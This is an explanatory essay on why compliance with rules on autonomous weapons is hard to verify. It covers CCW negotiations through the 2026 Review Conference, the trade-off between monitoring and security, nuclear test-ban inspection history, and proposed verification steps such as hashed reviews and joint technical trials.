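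Under the 1980 convention, governments report on their own compliance, and no inspectors visit to check. Its 1996 protocol on mines and booby traps requires parties to report every year, consult each other about problems and punish people who wilfully kill or injure civilians in breach of it. In 2006 the parties agreed to report on their compliance with the convention as a whole too, and set up a pool of experts to help them.

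States began discussing autonomous weapons in informal meetings in 2014 and moved the talks to the Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. That year Switzerland proposed a "compliance-based approach", which addressed what a weapon needs in order to comply with IHL but not how other states would know that it complied. France and Germany suggested a political declaration with voluntary transparency measures. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which concerns legal reviews of new weapons, but none of which provides for checks by outsiders.

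Researchers and campaigners raised verification more directly. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of independent researchers, published the working paper *Verifying LAWS Regulation* in 2019. The panel distinguishes human control that engineers build into a weapon from control that people exercise when they use it. Inspectors could look for built-in control in peacetime, but would mostly need records of attacks to judge how people exercised control. In 2020, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published elements for a treaty, built around a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Such lists from campaigners include reporting and verification among the parts a treaty would need, but do not explain how inspectors would examine software.

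By 2026 the word in the draft that came closest to giving outside investigators a tool was "traceable". Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, reported that some participants at a January consultation wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Traceability returned in the July draft. According to a United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom objected at the final session that "traceable" generally refers to the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's outputs. It could accept the idea if the text tied it to explainability, but preferred to mention explainability alone. Mexico and Peru wanted to keep both.

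The adopted text contains neither "reliability" nor "traceability", as Brazil complained a week later. The loss of "traceability" matters because a weapon can be explainable to its owner without keeping any record of a particular attack. An engineer might be able to explain why the software tends to confuse buses with trucks, but if the weapon destroyed a bus, nobody could establish what its sensors had detected.

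The duty to investigate incidents also became weaker. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report possible violations. Peru was willing to drop "internal", which would have left room for outside investigators, and Ukraine said the duty does not lie exclusively within a state's own jurisdiction. But when the chair introduced the revised draft on 3 September, he said the paragraph now held only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to another United Nations transcript.

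The elements text appears to contain no international verification. When the chair summarised it for the Review Conference's preparatory committee, he listed the description of the weapons, the rules of IHL, human control and judgment, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He mentioned no inspections, declarations or treaty organisation. According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript of the interpretation, France's delegate did include "verification measures" in a list of the report's contents. The delegate did not explain the phrase, which probably referred to checks that states make on their own weapons.

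Just before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record that nobody should read it "as requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a United Nations transcript. An inspector would need these to examine a weapon's recognition software directly. A secret test that showed the inspector only the number of violations would arguably respect Turkey's condition, but no such test was under discussion.

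### Why a legal review is not verification

What states have agreed about checking weapons mostly concerns national legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Military lawyers reviewing a loitering munition might read the test reports, question the engineers and ask how commanders plan to use it. They could approve it for attacks on tanks in open country but forbid its use in towns until the engineers had tested it there. A good review can stop an unlawful weapon before it hurts anyone. The reviewers also have an advantage over any foreign inspector, because their own government can show them the code.

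The reviewers work for the government whose weapon they are judging, and that government does not have to publish their findings or show the evidence to other states. A rival who hears that a munition passed its review learns only that the owner considers it lawful, which the rival probably assumed already. The review also covers a type of weapon and its expected use, so it does not establish which program is running in a particular munition or whether an operator approved a particular strike.

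Ukraine pointed out in September that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures for reviewing weapons, while some parties have none. It regards reviews as an emerging standard of international law. Turkey, which is not a party, insisted that each state conduct reviews only according to its own obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, asked in March for the draft's measures on reviews, testing and training to become the basis of binding law.

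Software updates make it hard to decide when a weapon should be reviewed. The December draft said states should review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Britain wanted "material" instead of "significant", because reviewers know that standard better. The group did not settle the matter. After the adoption, the United States said delegations had lacked the time to agree on when and how to review modifications, and France listed reviews of modified systems among the points still missing. A government could therefore say it had reviewed a munition even if it had reviewed only the first version of the software and installed forty updates since.

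### What the Review Conference decided

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the year before the conference. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The ICRC also considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a binding treaty. After states had weakened the text, Human Rights Watch still judged it sufficient in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

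On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, reports that they wanted 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. At the conference, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) pressed as a bloc for a binding treaty within a year. A proposal to finish one by 2028 had wider support.

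The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened. By Thursday evening someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the text on screen in the closed meeting referred to a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood. During the night this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

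The Geneva talks gave the Group of Governmental Experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said the process should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. The Swiss government called the compromise a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

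Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may harm verification more than losing the word "negotiate". States could choose to inspect each other under a politically binding agreement, but inspectors would have nothing to test if the agreement contained only general advice.

The positions that governments took between September and November differed on both the treaty and the checks:

| Government or group | A binding treaty | Checking compliance |
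|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms | Voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their obligations |
| Russia | Sees no need for new restrictions | Each state should choose its own forms of human control |
| China | Supports developing rules, with a mandate that everyone accepts | No proposal in its September statement |
| Turkey | Opposes any step towards one | No duty to share code or training data |
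| India | Wants more time for discussion | A forum where states discuss how they apply the agreed elements |
| United Kingdom | Did not join the October call for negotiations | Voluntary exchange of practice on legal reviews |
| France | Joined the October call | More expert work on reviews of modified systems, testing and accountability |
| Seven-state bloc | A treaty within a year | Brazil and Mexico wanted stronger language on traceability |

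China's position is ambiguous. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 working paper it described unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly, as ones that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started. An owner could then exempt a drone by giving it an off switch. An inspector could easily check compliance with such a rule, but the rule would restrict very little.

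Several governments that favour binding rules also worry about who would join. Singapore said in September that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. In November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, but the consensus rule allowed a single state to block one. Panama had suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority can call a conference on a new protocol. That would start talks, but if the conference kept to the CCW's habit of consensus, Russia could still block the result. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

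### Enough to catch a cheat, too much to be safe

Delegates in Geneva said little about why they would refuse inspectors, since nobody was pressing them to admit any. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). If two rivals both spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage over the other, both would be better off agreeing to spend less. Coe and Vaynman start by asking why such agreements have been so rare.

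Their answer is that an agreement needs monitoring, and monitoring has two effects. It assures each side that the other is complying, but it also reveals things that could help in an attack. In simplified form, let *m* be how much the inspectors can see. They can detect cheating only if *m* is at least *d*, and the inspected state is safe only if *m* is no more than *s*. An agreement is possible when

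*d* ≤ *m* ≤ *s*,

so if *d* is greater than *s*, no level of inspection will do. Both governments may sincerely want the limit and intend to keep it, and they will still fail to agree.

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors had to investigate the organisations that hid Iraq's weapons programmes, which overlapped with those that protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence used the inspections to listen to these organisations' communications. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, they struck some of the same organisations as well as suspected weapons sites. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. Its leaders had a good deal to hide, but even a government with no forbidden weapons would have had reason to fear those inspections.

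Both sides of the inequality make targeting software hard to inspect. The amount an inspector needs to see, *d*, is high because the software is invisible from outside and can change in minutes. The amount an owner can safely show, *s*, is low because every munition of a type may run the same program. A New START inspector who counted the warheads on one missile learned only about that missile, but a way to make a recognition network miss a tank would work against every munition running that network. If it defeated one strike in five, an army with 10,000 munitions would lose the equivalent of 2,000 of them.

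Even a register of software versions could help an enemy, because an entry for an emergency patch would show that a trick the enemy had used against the software had been working. An army might accept a register that was kept secret for six months, but then nobody else could use it to detect a violation in time to respond.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspection when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs picked up underground explosions, but in the early 1960s scientists could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for spying.

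In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He thought an American negotiator had indicated that this would be enough, but the negotiator denied it. The United States had already reduced its demand from at least a dozen to between eight and ten, and early in 1963 it came down to seven. Khrushchev complained to a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and now looked foolish. Kennedy had to consider the Senate, where many members thought even seven was too few.

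A hypothetical example shows roughly how much the extra four inspections would have helped. Suppose there were 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and inspectors chose which to visit at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three visits would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it and seven visits a 7 per cent chance. If ten were secret tests, three visits would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one and seven a 53 per cent chance. Seven inspections would therefore have been much better at detecting a programme of tests, though even seven would have been unlikely to catch a single test. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

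Moscow saw each inspection as a chance for the other side to gather intelligence, whether or not a test had taken place. The two governments also disagreed about who would conduct inspections and how, so agreeing on five inspections would not have ended the dispute. In August 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor largely from outside the other's territory, and they continued testing underground.

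The equivalent for autonomous weapons would be to limit only what outsiders can see, such as the size of armed drones. The 1963 treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers kept developing new warheads. An agreement on visible features of drones would likewise leave states free to develop the targeting software.

Improved seismographs reduced the need for visits to verify limits on nuclear tests. But an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and strategy, argued that better monitoring worsens the secrecy problem. This is plausible for tools that simply reveal more. If an inspector's AI system can find weaknesses in a program within hours, the program's owner has more reason to withhold it.

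This argument is less persuasive for tools that reveal only one answer. An information barrier or a zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector learn that a model passed its tests without learning how it works. In the inequality, such a tool raises *s* without raising *d*. The owner still has to believe that the tool leaks nothing, and a government that expects its rival to have better code-breakers may not. That doubt has been harder to dismiss since December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

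### When "unverifiable" is an excuse

A government that dislikes a limit can avoid defending the weapon by saying that nobody could check compliance. Statements in Geneva give some reason to suspect this motive, because they include objections that even perfect inspection would not remove. Russia told the preparatory committee that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that these weapons have "big advantages" which could reduce harm in war. Turkey opposed any move towards a binding treaty.

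The demand for verification is also selective. Neither IHL's ban on attacking civilians nor the CCW's ban on blinding lasers has inspectors. Governments accepted these rules because they expected them to influence armies through training, manuals, courts and damage to the reputation of states that break them.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could work through some of the same channels. One of the most direct is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires each party to review new weapons against every rule of international law that binds it. If a party joined a treaty containing the specimen clause, its lawyers would have to check whether a new munition could be used in keeping with the clause. Engineers would therefore learn of the rule long before any inspection. This review may change what a law-abiding state builds, though it gives a rival only weak evidence of compliance.

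These channels work best in states where lawyers can block a general's decision and newspapers can report it, so an unverified treaty may restrain some parties much more than others. How much this matters depends on what the rule requires states to give up. A state that refrains from attacking ambulances loses little even if its enemy attacks them, but one that gives up autonomous attacks while its enemy secretly keeps them could lose a battle wherever jamming cuts the radio links. Secrecy is therefore a serious reason to hesitate over limits on autonomous attacks, though it is a weak excuse for rejecting rules like the one protecting ambulances.

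If a government says it would accept a limit if compliance could be verified, other states can test its sincerity by asking it to help develop the means of verification. The American commission that called such arms control unverifiable in 2021 also recommended developing the technology to verify it. A government that objects to inspection and also declines to take part in trials, even with equipment that holds no secrets, probably objects to the limit itself.

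### Smaller steps

Information exchange is the easiest step because even reluctant governments have suggested it. In September the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states carry out their obligations, calling them a confidence-building measure useful in its own right. Britain likewise argued for sharing practice on legal reviews. If governments exchange only manuals and organisation charts, their rivals will learn almost nothing about compliance. They would learn more from a list of the weapon types each state has reviewed, the terrain and weather in which it tested them, and the kinds of change that lead to a new review. A false entry could also cause trouble later for the state that made it, as Syria's explanation for its barite did.

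A state could back up these statements without opening its files by depositing a hash of each finished review with a neutral office. If one of its munitions hit a bus two years later, the state could show investigators the review and use the hash to prove that it was not written after the attack. The hash would not prove that the review was any good.

Joint technical trials would help more. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. The Americans favoured burying a cable near the explosion, where the spreading shock wave would crush it, while the Soviets preferred seismographs. Trying both methods gave negotiators results to discuss instead of suspicions. In 1990 the two governments ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, with a new protocol that allowed both methods.

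Two or three states could begin a verification trial for autonomous weapons by building a munition that nobody intends to use. It would have commercial parts, a simple recognition network and a dummy warhead. One team would secretly install a forbidden program in some of the munitions, and the others would try to find it with hashes, tests and attack records. After a few rounds, they would have the first measured detection rates and a list of tricks that worked. The United States suggested in September that a future expert group might need subgroups on particular legal or technical questions. A technical subgroup could plan the trial during 2027 and 2028, before states settle the instrument's legal form. Russia could still prevent the CCW from organising it, but a few willing governments could run it themselves.

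Voluntary record-keeping, such as Altmann's idea of depositing hashes of attack recordings, is mainly useful to the army that keeps the records, because it can leave out the attacks it regrets. The deposits would be more convincing if the equipment made them automatically for every attack in a named area or by a named unit, and if the army announced this in advance, because any missing entry would then need an explanation.

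Unverified pledges are the easiest commitments for states to make. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side offered the other any means of checking. The pledge is believable mainly because both governments already had strong reasons not to let a program start a nuclear war, and because they give up little by keeping it. It also permits heavy reliance on AI. For example, a president with six minutes to decide could rely on an AI system's warning of an attack and still formally be in control.

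A similar pledge about drones is less likely to hold, because commanders gain something from autonomous attacks whenever the enemy jams a radio, and thousands of officers would have to keep the promise rather than two presidents. Such a pledge would be more credible if outsiders might one day catch a government breaking it. That isn't possible with a promise to keep "appropriate human control", but it is more feasible with a promise that every loitering munition will carry a working receiver for a stop command. Anyone who recovered an intact wreck without a working receiver would have evidence against the state that made it.
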